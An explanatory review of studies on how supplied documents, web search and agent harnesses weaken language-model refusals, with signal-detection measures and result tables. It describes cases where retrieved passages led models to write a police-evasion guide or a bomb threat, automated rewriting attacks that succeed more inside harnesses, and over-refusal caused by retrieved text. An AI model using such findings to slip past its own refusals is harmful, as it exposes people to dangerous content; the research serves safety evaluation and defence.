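# Why supplied documents make language models refuse less, and how models should weigh provenance

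## What does it mean for a document to lower a refusal threshold?

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Researchers have mostly studied refusal by giving the model a question on its own. In ordinary use, the model's context, which is the full text it works from, often also includes material such as a contract the user pasted in, a company's manuals, or web search results. Any text in the context alongside the request is a supplied document. Supplied documents can lead a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, even when the documents look harmless.

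In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, to write a guide for evading the police during a high-speed car chase. Given only the request and a short instruction, the model declined and offered to help with something else. When they sent the same request with five passages from Wikipedia, the model wrote the guide.

None of the five passages gives advice on getting away. They cover the history of police pursuits, the opening of the article on car chases, Spitfire pilots in the Second World War, legal criticism of police chases, and a fugitive bank robber. Most of the guide came from what the model had learned in training. An and colleagues traced one tip to a passage about GPS trackers that police use to follow fleeing cars, but the guide recommended the trackers as a means of escape. The guide also warned that fleeing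 is illegal and suggested surrender. The model therefore already had nearly all the information it wrote, but had declined to write it without the documents.

One case is weak evidence of how often documents have this effect. Across more than 5,000 harmful questions, the same model's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% when it was given passages, so it still refused most of the questions.

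### Refusal, and how documents reach the model

Refusal is a trained tendency. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with suitable responses, and they use human ratings of its answers to train it towards the kind raters prefer. A written policy guides this training. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, the model should follow users' and developers' instructions except in certain categories, where it should refuse or give a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe.

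The same training can also cause over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, often because it sounds bad. One test question is how to create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. Developers consider over-refusal a problem. In *Claude’s Constitution*, the text that Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith list refusing a reasonable request over "possible but highly unlikely harms" among the behaviours they do not want. Documents can make over-refusal more common too. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes harmless questions that models decline because the retrieved passages contain harmful text. A full account of how documents affect refusal therefore has to allow for increases as well as decreases.

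The car-chase passages reached Llama-3-8B through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages and the model answers with them in view. According to *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), RAG reduces invented facts, gives models access to a company's private documents, allows updates without retraining, and lets answers point to their sources. An and colleagues split English Wikipedia into about 20 million passages and picked the top five for each query using BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. BM25 probably picked the passage about Spitfires because it contains "evade", "chase" and "high speed".

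A template then joins everything into one input. In the notation of An and colleagues the response is

r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q)

where G is the model, i the instruction, D_k the k best passages, q the question, and ⊕ the joining. Without retrieval it is r = G(i′ ⊕ q). The prime on i′ is easy to miss, and it matters. Without documents the instruction was to use only the model's own knowledge; with documents it was to use only the documents. The comparison therefore changes two things, the passages and the order to rely on them, although An and colleagues kept the wording as close as they could. They also tried an instruction that allowed both sources, and the share of unsafe answers came out nearly the same.

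RAG is one way for a document to reach a model, and any of three parties can supply it. The user can paste it in. The operator, the business that builds a product on the model, can write it into the standing instructions or connect a database for the search step to use. The model can also fetch it. A model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and decides when to answer is called a search agent. In real systems, these routes overlap. In the car-chase experiment, the researchers chose Wikipedia as the collection, as an operator would, but the wording of the user's question determined which five passages were retrieved.

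Developers have begun to use the conversation format to record how text reached the model. Under OpenAI's rules, each message has a role (system, developer, user or tool) that determines how much authority its instructions have. Tool outputs and quoted text have none by default. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) groups documents, search results and tool results as "conversational inputs", whether a user shared them or Claude found them through its own search. It asks Claude to treat any instructions inside them as information, not as commands.

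Both rules address instructions that someone has planted in a document. The Wikipedia passages contained no instructions to the model, but it still stopped refusing. Rules about whose instructions to follow therefore don't settle how much a passage without instructions should affect a refusal. The route, meaning who put the passage in the context, is also only one part of its provenance, along with who wrote it and where it was published. The same Wikipedia paragraph could arrive by any of the three routes.

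### Measuring the threshold

If a model refuses fewer harmful requests when documents are present, it may have become more likely to answer requests of every kind, or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities.

Signal detection theory describes how an observer decides, on uncertain evidence, whether a signal is present. For refusal, the observer is the model and the signal is a harmful request. Requests can be placed on a scale according to the model's estimate of how harmful they are. Harmful requests cluster towards the top and harmless ones towards the bottom, but the two bell-shaped clusters overlap because some harmless requests sound worse than some harmful ones. The refusal threshold is a point on this scale above which the model refuses.

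Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, count the refusal of a harmful request as a hit and the refusal of a harmless one as a false alarm. Write H for the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and FA for the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two clusters in units of their spread. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines the criterion, c, as the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the clusters. When c = 0, the bar is at the midpoint, and the model fails to refuse harmful requests at the same rate as it refuses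 harmless ones.

A lower c means more refusal, because more requests meet the threshold. When people say a document "lowers" a model's threshold, they usually mean that the model has become readier to answer, which on this scale is a rise in c.

Suppose that, without documents, a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. With documents, it refuses 80% of harmful requests. The table shows two ways this could happen.

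| Condition | H | FA | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No documents | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| Documents, only the bar has moved | 0.80 | about 0.02 | 2.93 | 0.62 |
| Documents, the clusters have moved closer | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Suppose refusals of harmful requests drop from 95% to 80%. If refusals of harmless requests also fall, from 10% to about 2%, the model distinguishes the two as well as before but needs stronger signs of harm before it refuses. If they stay at 10%, the model has become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Testing only harmful requests would not show which of these happened.

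In the last row, c is 0.22 even though the bar stays 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless cluster. The value changes because c is measured from the midpoint between the two clusters, which moves down when the harmful cluster does. A change in c is therefore not enough to show that only the threshold moved; one also has to look at d′.

The two cases need different repairs. If the model has only raised its bar for refusing, a developer can train the bar back down and recover the old behaviour, refusing 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. If d′ is 2.12, lowering the bar can't recover that behaviour, because refusing 95% of harmful requests would mean refusing about 32% of harmless ones.

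Both patterns occur in real models, though the clearest figures come from images rather than documents. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured refusal of text requests with and without a plain white picture attached. With the picture, one version of the open model LLaVA-1.5 refused 29.3% of harmful requests, down from 61.8%, and 4.8% of harmless ones, down from 20.9%. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.1 in both conditions, while c rises from about 0.26 to 1.11, so the threshold moved but the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones barely changed. In another model, Pixtral-12B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 48.2% to 23.8% while refusals of harmless ones barely changed (3.6% and 4.2%). Its d′ fell from about 1.75 to 1.02, meaning it became worse at telling the two apart.

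Sometimes both quantities change. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the same formulas to AI agents that must decide when not to act. GPT-5.5 leaned further towards acting than GPT-5.4, with c rising from 0.13 to 0.47, but it also discriminated better, with d′ rising from 1.37 to 1.78. Between two generations of DeepSeek's model, c also moved towards acting, from 0.49 to 0.76, but d′ barely changed.

Telling the two changes apart requires harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and the harmless ones must include some that the model might refuse. If a model never refuses trivia questions, it will still answer them after its threshold moves. Zhang and colleagues used 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky. Without an image, the models refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of them, so the refusal rate could rise or fall. An and colleagues compared answers with and without documents on 5,592 questions,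 all of them harmful. Their result shows that refusals fell, but not which of the two changes was responsible.

The formulas also make the simplifying assumption that the two clusters have equal spread. They break down when a model refuses all or none of the requests in a set, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a refusal to the count and one request to the total before dividing. The measures d′ and c describe a model's behaviour, and the model may have nothing inside it that corresponds to a single scale of harmfulness with a threshold.

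### Three explanations

Knowing which quantity moved would still leave the question of why a few paragraphs of Wikipedia should move it. There are three candidate answers.

One explanation, implied authorization, is that the model takes a supplied document as a sign that someone with the authority to approve the task has done so. For example, an operator who loads a system with material on police pursuits would appear to the model to have approved questions about them.

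The "publication as licence" explanation is that the model treats content as safe to repeat because it has already been published. If an encyclopedia covers a subject openly, another account would seem to add little harm.

Plain weakening is the explanation that documents make a model refuse less without the model drawing any conclusion about permission or publication. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) attributes the loss of safety to the mere presence of retrieved text. Another possible cause, suspected by An and colleagues, is that combining sources into an answer is unlike the tasks in safety training.

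## How much do supplied documents change what models refuse?

In studies published in 2025, supplied documents made most models answer more harmful requests. Unsafe answers rose by up to 17 percentage points in one large test, and refusals fell by up to 58 points in another. Those models are now old, and no developer appears to have published a direct comparison for a current frontier model. The closest recent evidence, from October 2026, is mixed.

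### Eleven models reading Wikipedia

Llama-3-8B, which wrote the car-chase guide, was one of eleven models that An and colleagues tested on the same 5,592 questions. The others included small open models such as Mistral-7B, two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, and two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions came from nine public collections and fell into 16 categories based on OpenAI's usage policy. The categories include malware and harm to children, but also political campaigning, tailored financial advice and the unauthorized practice of law, so an answer that counts as unsafe isn't always dangerous.

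Llama Guard 2, a model Meta trained to detect unsafe text, judged every answer. It agreed with a second judge model 85% of the time. The 15% disagreement is large compared with the 9-point effect, but many of a judge's errors should cancel out when it grades the same model with and without documents. They would not cancel if the judge tended to rate answers that draw on an encyclopedia as safer, or less safe, than they are.

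The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 2 classed as unsafe. A set of five passages counts as unsafe if at least one contains a harmful answer to the question. An and colleagues give separate rates for safe and unsafe sets. The "all passages" column is the average of those rates, weighted by how often each kind of set occurred (94.7% safe, 5.3% unsafe).

| Model | No documents | All passages | Safe passages | Unsafe passages |
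| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 22.0 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 37.1 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
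| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 38.8 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Eight of the eleven models changed markedly, while the last three in the table barely changed. Zephyr, a version of Mistral without the safety training, already answered so many harmful questions that it had few refusals left for documents to weaken. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust model, though its rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 1.0%. On 5,592 questions, that is a rise from about 17 unsafe answers to about 57, an increase of 40 compared with roughly 500 for Llama-3-8B.

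Gemma-7B looked safer than it was because it was poor at answering questions from supplied passages. An and colleagues gave every model 445 harmless questions along with passages that contained the answers. Gemma got 42.5% right and refused 22.2%, often because it wrongly treated the passages as irrelevant. No other model refused more than 4.7%. A model that can't find harmless answers in supplied text will also fail to write many harmful ones, so a test that counts only unsafe answers will make it look cautious.

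The "safe passages" column suggests that harmful content in the passages doesn't explain most of the unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of questions even when all five passages were safe. These made up 81.8% of all its unsafe answers, so removing every unsafe passage from the collection would have left most of the problem in place. Some passages labelled safe may still have been harmful, because a passage counted as unsafe only if two models both flagged it, and the researchers then corrected false alarms by hand.

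The table's columns for safe and unsafe passages cover different questions, so the roughly fourfold difference for Llama-3-8B (7.9% against 31.5%) may not be due to the passages alone. Most of the unsafe passages turned up for questions about malware, which was already one of the model's weakest categories without documents. *RAG-Safety-Bench* avoids this problem by changing the passages while keeping the questions fixed.

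An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when the supplied passages were safe, and found two behaviours. Sometimes the model repurposed a passage. For example, it used a passage explaining why people deny climate change and how to answer them to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases it added harmful material from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues don't say how common each behaviour was.

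The second behaviour is odd in Llama-3-8B, which drew almost everything in the car-chase guide from its training but kept closely to the documents on harmless questions. It answered 65.2% of those questions correctly with the right passages and 0.3% with five random passages, so it was hardly using its own knowledge. Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Medium relied less on the documents, answering about 12% and 29% correctly with random passages.

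Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Even a single passage noticeably changed a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to increase the number of unsafe answers.

Documents did not help every kind of attack, however. An and colleagues also used two automated methods that search for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful question. Strings that worked on Llama-3-8B without documents mostly failed once passages were in the context, so the passages did not simply switch off refusal. Each string is tuned to one exact input, so changing the input probably breaks it.

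### Letting the model search

Supplying five encyclopedia passages is a fairly mild test. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu and colleagues built agents that could decide whether to search. One agent searched Wikipedia. The other two searched the web through the same search engine but ran on different software frameworks, Agno and AutoGen. The models were GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the share of harmful prompts they refused on XSTest, a standard refusal test, with 95% intervals. The "uncensored" models are copies of the open ones, altered to remove an internal feature that drives refusal.

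| Model | No search | Wikipedia agent | Web agent (Agno) | Web agent (AutoGen) | Uncensored, no search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.09 | 0.55 ± 0.09 | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 0.88 ± 0.05 | 0.88 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.06 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.79 ± 0.07 | 0.78 ± 0.08 | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.75 ± 0.08 |
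| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.08 | 0.79 ± 0.09 | 0.78 ± 0.09 | 0.47 ± 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.06 | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.85 ± 0.06 | not tested |

Every model refused less as an agent, by 7 to 41 points. These figures don't support the abstract's claim that refusals decline consistently as access widens from nothing to Wikipedia to the open web. For four of the five models, the Wikipedia and web agents' refusal rates are within a few points of each other. For Qwen2.5-3B, one web agent refused less than the Wikipedia agent and the other refused more, so the choice of framework mattered more than the breadth of the search.

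The abstract also states that agents built on safety-trained models often behave more unsafely than uncensored models without retrieval. But when Yu and colleagues tested four open models on two benchmarks of harmful requests, XSTest and SafeArena (a set of harmful web tasks), the uncensored version of each model refused least on both. The margin was sometimes tiny (46% against 47% for Mistral on SafeArena). The abstract's claim does fit some of their results on questions that invite stereotypes, as well as a separate test in which Llama-3.2-3B searched Wikipedia by meaning instead of by keyword. In that test, the model refused 36% of the SafeArena tasks, while its uncensored version refused 54%. But uncensored Llama still refused 79% of the XSTest prompts, so a model could refuse fewer of them than uncensored Llama and still refuse most.

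Models can also refuse less without producing much more harmful content. With Wikipedia access, Llama-3.2-3B's refusals on XSTest fell by 12 points, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 on a five-point scale where 5 means completely free of harmful content, so many of the extra answers must have been fairly harmless. Qwen2.5-3B's score fell further, from 4.91 to 4.27 with Wikipedia and to 4.14 with the Agno web agent.

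Yu and colleagues then tried to repair the agents with instructions. One instruction was to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before searching, and another was to check the answer afterwards. They describe the gains as limited, and the results also varied widely between agents. On XSTest, the instructions raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B's Wikipedia agent from 0.86 to 0.97, almost back to its original level. Qwen2.5-3B's Wikipedia agent recovered about half of its loss. Mistral's web agents did not improve, and GPT-4o-mini's Wikipedia agent fell from 0.85 to 0.76.

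They also tested whether the amount or the accuracy of retrieval caused the drop in refusals, using Llama-3.2-3B. An agent that ran one query and read one document showed most of the drop. Running four rounds of queries with ten documents each added only a little. Better search queries, which raised the share of relevant documents found from 16.8% to 49.7% on a separate test, left safety about the same or slightly better. The Wikipedia experiment also found that one document had a large effect, though extra passages seemed to matter more there.

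Wikipedia access reduced refusals less in larger models. On XSTest, the gap between Gemma with and without access shrank from 31 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 6 at 27 billion. On SafeArena, it shrank from 58 points to 21. The gap persists at every size, as Yu and colleagues stress, but the trend is a reason not to assume that current models would show gaps as large as the small models did. Yu and colleagues also tested Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing product at the time, which refused 79% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 97% for a plain model. Operator had its own instructions and many abilities besides search, so that difference can't be attributed to documents.

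Like the Wikipedia experiment, this one can't show whether the refusal threshold moved or the model got worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Yu and colleagues ran 250 harmless XSTest prompts through Llama-3.2-3B, but they don't report how often it refused them. They found no significant difference in how harmful the answers were with and without web search (4.45 and 4.39 out of 5).

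### Separating the documents from the tools

An agent's input changes before any document arrives, because the developer has to describe the available tools to the model. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this change alone in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. In one condition, the model saw tool descriptions but was told to reply in ordinary conversation. No documents were involved.

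Refusals fell in all eight models. Qwen3-32B went from 96.8% to 73.0%, Gemma-4-31B from 94.5% to 79.1%, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b from 99.8% to 82.6%. When Rodríguez and colleagues removed a conflicting instruction to call a tool, the drops were smaller (to 81.1%, 85.7% and 88.9%). The before and after figures aren't fully comparable because a judge model graded the plain conversations, while in the tool conditions the researchers checked whether the model had called the harmful function. Even so, some of the decline that Yu and colleagues found probably comes from the tools.

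*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) better separates the effect of a page's text from the effect of fetching it with a tool. The study paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages on the same subjects, ranging from warnings to instructions. Either the model fetched the page with a tool, or the researchers pasted the same text into the prompt. Across eight open models, the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5 was 1.80 with no page, 2.47 with a pasted page and 2.66 with a fetched one, so more than three-quarters of the increase appeared without any tool. The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% with a fetched one.

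That is a much larger jump than most models showed with Wikipedia passages. Several differences between the experiments could explain it. Nawal and colleagues selected their pages for relevance, and some directly enabled the harmful act. They also told the model to carry out the request "based on the content", which links the harmful task to the page more closely than a general instruction to answer from documents does.

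They repeated part of the test on six commercial or larger models, comparing no page with pages that argued against the harmful behaviour. Scores for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet rose by only 0.07 to 0.09 on the five-point scale. DeepSeek-V3 rose by 0.22, Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.39 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.61. So this kind of page had almost no effect on some well-defended models but did affect others of a similar age. All six are at least a generation behind the current models.

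### Where things stand in late 2026

The most recent models with a matched comparison are OpenAI's. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, October 2026) tested four of them on 50 requests to make chemical compounds more harmful. Each model was run alone and then inside five agent harnesses, the instructions, tools and software that turn a model into a scientific assistant. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in three tries when the request was not disguised.

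| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| CACTUS | 4 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Biomni | 24 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| STELLA | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| DrugAgent | 72 | 50 | 28 | 4 |

Each request is worth 2 points, so the small differences mean little. The large differences are mostly in the older models and in DrugAgent. GPT-6-Luna shows no increase in any harness.

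Harmful answers from GPT-6-Luna, the newest model, stayed rare inside DrugAgent, but its outright refusals fell from 46% of requests on its own to 8.7%. The extra answers could be safe completions of the kind OpenAI now trains for, or failed attempts at difficult chemistry. Lee and colleagues note that their totals don't show what the remaining answers contained. Failed attempts are a real possibility because DrugAgent also made the three older models worse at ordinary science questions, cutting GPT-5.2's score from 62% to 28%.

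GPT-6-Luna also became more vulnerable to attack inside a harness. Lee and colleagues used an automated attack that rewrites a request based on the model's earlier replies. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-6-Luna alone and on 8% to 30% when the model was inside a harness. For GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%.

It is unclear how much of this increase is due to documents, because a harness changes the instructions, the number of steps and the tools all at once, and not every harness supplies passages to read. When Lee and colleagues switched off the tools in Biomni, the attack's success rate rose from 56% to 60% against GPT-5.5 and fell from 28% to 22% against GPT-6-Luna. Removing STELLA's external tools changed the success rate by only 2 points with either model. Most of the increase in those two harnesses must therefore come from something other than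 what the tools return. An earlier paper, *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025), likewise found that agents that write long research reports answered harmful requests that the same model refused on its own, but it too compares whole systems.

Developers' safety reports don't establish how much supplied documents change refusals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) lists a violation rate of 0.00 for harmful questions in chat and 0.30 for AgentHarm, but the two figures come from different sets of requests, so the gap may reflect the tasks as much as the tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither comparison tests the same model on the same requests with and without search.

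OpenAI has already made this kind of comparison for factual errors. ChatGPT agent, a product that acts on the web for its user, can always browse, so OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* report compared it with a browsing-enabled version of an older model, o3. On those tests, o3 did better with browsing than it had in its original report. Researchers could use nearly the same setup to run a fixed set of harmful requests with and without browsing.

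Refusal rates still have room to fall. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models without documents refuse between 59.7% and 98.4% of the prompts in public sets of harmful requests, depending on the model and the set. The paper also explains that a commercial product's refusal rate can mislead because a separate classifier may stop a request before the model finishes answering, the model may write a refusal itself, or a filter may remove the answer afterwards. On one set of harmless requests that sound risky, the classifier blocked 17.4% of those sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. A test with search on and off would have to record which of these stopped each request, because a classifier that reads only the user's message would give the same verdict in both conditions and could hide a change in how often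 the model refuses.

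## Which features of a document make the difference?

A document might change a model's behaviour because it contains the harmful answer, because it shares the request's subject, or simply because it makes the input longer. Harmful text can also appear beside a harmless question, where the risk is that the model refuses too much. Comparing answers with and without documents doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but several studies have tried to separate them. Documents that contain the answer have the largest effect, though only part of that effect is a loss of refusal.

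### Documents that contain the answer

For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, released in September 2026, two researchers at the University of Ottawa had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Wikipedia articles on dangerous subjects and write harmful questions that the articles could help answer. They put 346 of these questions, covering 20 kinds of harm from fraud to explosives, to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with on-topic documents, and with random articles on subjects such as gardening and birds. The on-topic documents were usually three articles on related subjects, and the researchers kept a question only if another model found no answer in those articles.

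The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly. The last two columns come from a separate set of harmless questions.

| Model | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, answer-bearing | Harmful, on-topic | Harmful, random | Harmless, no documents | Harmless, answer-bearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 87.8 |
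| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 84.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 91.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 82.4 |

These rates measure how often the answers were correct. To measure harm separately, the researchers used three safety classifiers and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The harm rates were lower than the accuracy rates, partly because the classifiers did not flag some accurate answers that described historical events or included a note about educational use. Every model had its highest rates on both measures when given the document that contained the answer.

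Much of that rise may have nothing to do with refusal, because the documents also supply information the model lacked. On the harmless questions, documents raised accuracy from 4–10% to 82–92%. Suppose Llama was willing to answer 46% of the harmful questions with or without a document. If it knew 14% of the answers itself and could find 90% of them in the documents, it would get 6.4% right without documents and about 41% right with them, which almost exactly matches its actual scores.

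The last column gives a rough idea of how much the models still refused once they had the document. Qwen and Ministral answered harmful questions from documents about as accurately as harmless ones, so they can't have been refusing much. Llama and Phi got 41% of the harmful questions right and around 90% of the harmless ones. The comparison is only rough because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty and scoring, and 42% of the answer-bearing documents contained only part of the answer.

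Across the five models, those better at using documents tended to give fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.70), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. So the weakness at using documents that made Gemma-7B look safe in the earlier Wikipedia experiment doesn't explain the differences here, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

### "I will not" and "the documents do not say"

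Random documents produced the fewest correct answers and the least judged harm in all five models, partly because they gave the model another reason to decline. In the conditions with documents, the instruction was to use only those documents, so a model given an article about birds has no information it can use to answer a question about explosives.

When asked what method a particular text describes for causing fatal car accidents, Phi declined without documents because discussing harmful activities wasn't appropriate. Given random documents, it declined because they were about gardening and botanical gardens. Both replies are safe, but only the first shows that the model detected the harm. A model that declines because its documents don't cover the question may well answer once a better search finds one that does.

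The researchers had a judge model sort refusals by the reason given, to separate the two kinds. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with on-topic documents and even more common with random ones. The judge agreed with human annotators about 85% of the time. Most disagreements were over replies that began with a disclaimer that the information was missing but still gave an answer. The humans didn't count these as refusals.

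The instruction to use only the documents also affects the on-topic results. A model that obeys it can't answer from articles that lack the answer, even if its refusal has weakened. Gemma's drop from 25.7% to 8.7% could come from following the instruction, so it doesn't show that on-topic text leaves refusal intact.

Qwen was the exception. Its judged harm was clearly higher with on-topic documents than with none, although its accuracy barely moved (15.9% and 17.3%). The extra harmful answers therefore probably drew on general knowledge and lacked the specific facts the benchmark requires. Asked about dispersing a chemical agent, Qwen refused when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, it said they didn't contain the details, then offered a list of considerations for doing it. With random documents, it said only that they were irrelevant.

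### Sharing the request's subject

Nawal and colleagues tested the effect of topic more directly by swapping each relevant web page for an unrelated one. Fetching a relevant page had raised the average harmfulness score from 1.80 to 2.66 out of 5, but with an unrelated page the score was 1.72. Fetching a page therefore raised the average score only when the page was about the subject of the request.

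This counts against the conclusion in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* that the loss of safety is largely independent of what the agent retrieves. The evidence for it came from varying the number of documents and the accuracy of the search, neither of which takes the documents off topic.

Even pages that argued against the harmful act, including safety warnings, raised the average score to 2.25. Neutral pages raised it to 2.71 and pages that enabled the act to 2.91, so a neutral page had most of the effect of an enabling one. Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat until it was given a page for fire wardens on evacuation and incident reporting. It then wrote a detailed threat. Nawal and colleagues found that the harmful details in such answers were often absent from the page. When they masked the subject-specific words but kept the page's opposition to the act, the models went back to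 refusing.

Pages with different stances also vary in length and authority, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of stance. The prompt also asked for an answer "based on the content", which is difficult when the page is off-topic. Some models may have declined for that reason, which could have hidden a small effect of having any page at all.

### Why the Wikipedia experiments disagree

An and colleagues found that passages without a harmful answer still made most models less safe. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, when on-topic documents lacked the answer, judged harm was about the same as without documents, or lower, for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, and slightly higher for Phi. Only Qwen clearly fits An and colleagues' result. Both studies used Wikipedia and nearly the same instructions, so neither can explain the difference.

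The difference in requests is a more likely cause. The Ottawa researchers left out specialised advice, such as legal and medical questions, because what counts as harmful there depends heavily on context. They also left out requests to write harmful content. An and colleagues included both. The advice questions can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3-8B became less safe in all 16 of An and colleagues' categories, but the writing tasks could matter a good deal. A model can write a speech or a guide from general knowledge even when the supplied passage is only loosely related, but it can't take a specific fact from an article that doesn't contain it.

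*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of requests paired with long documents, provides some support for this. Models answered safely 46.3% of the time when the task was to answer a question, and less than 30% of the time when it was to write, brainstorm, summarise or rewrite. However, in every kind of task, including question answering, they answered safely less often with the documents than without them.

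The documents differed too. In the earlier experiment, the search picked paragraphs that shared words with the request. The newer benchmark's on-topic articles were sometimes quite distant from the question. For a question about making an incendiary device, they covered non-lethal weapons, a rocket launcher and a mortar. If closeness to the request weakens refusal, articles like these would have less effect. Some of the passages An and colleagues labelled safe may also have contained part of an answer, which the newer study checked for more strictly.

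The two studies had no models in common, but Nawal and colleagues tested three of the five models in the newer study. Pages opposing the harmful act raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90 but hardly changed the scores of Gemma-3-12B (from 2.02 to 1.97) or Llama-3.1-8B (from 1.76 to 1.93). The three models split the same way in the newer study's benchmark. Neutral pages did raise Gemma's score, to 2.61, so on-topic text can affect Gemma. Llama's score is a poor guide because 47% of its replies in the fetching condition contained only a tool call.

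Differences between judges are the least convincing explanation. Each study used the same judging method with and without documents, and in *RAG-Safety-Bench* the pattern across conditions was broadly the same whichever classifier was used.

The type of request and the closeness of the documents probably explain most of the disagreement, and differences between models add to it. One could test this by giving the newer models An and colleagues' requests and scoring writing tasks separately from factual questions.

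### Length

Most safety training uses short inputs, so a long context might weaken refusal whatever it contains. The Ottawa researchers concluded from their random condition that length alone isn't enough, but their test was weak because the random texts were sometimes very short. In the one example they print in full, the random documents totaled about 8,300 characters (one had 32) and the on-topic documents about 33,900.

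Lu and colleagues properly controlled for length. They tested each of 400 requests with no context, random words, unrelated documents and the original relevant documents, keeping the last three the same length. All four models tested were least safe with the relevant documents. The difference was large for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but small for the two Llama-3.1 models, where random words reduced safety nearly as much as relevant documents did.

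They then varied the length, adding the most relevant paragraphs first. The safety of the two GPT-4o models fell sharply with the first 500 words and hardly changed after that. The Llama models kept getting less safe as the context grew. The later paragraphs were less relevant than the earlier ones, so this continued fall is hard to explain by topic, and length probably contributed in those models.

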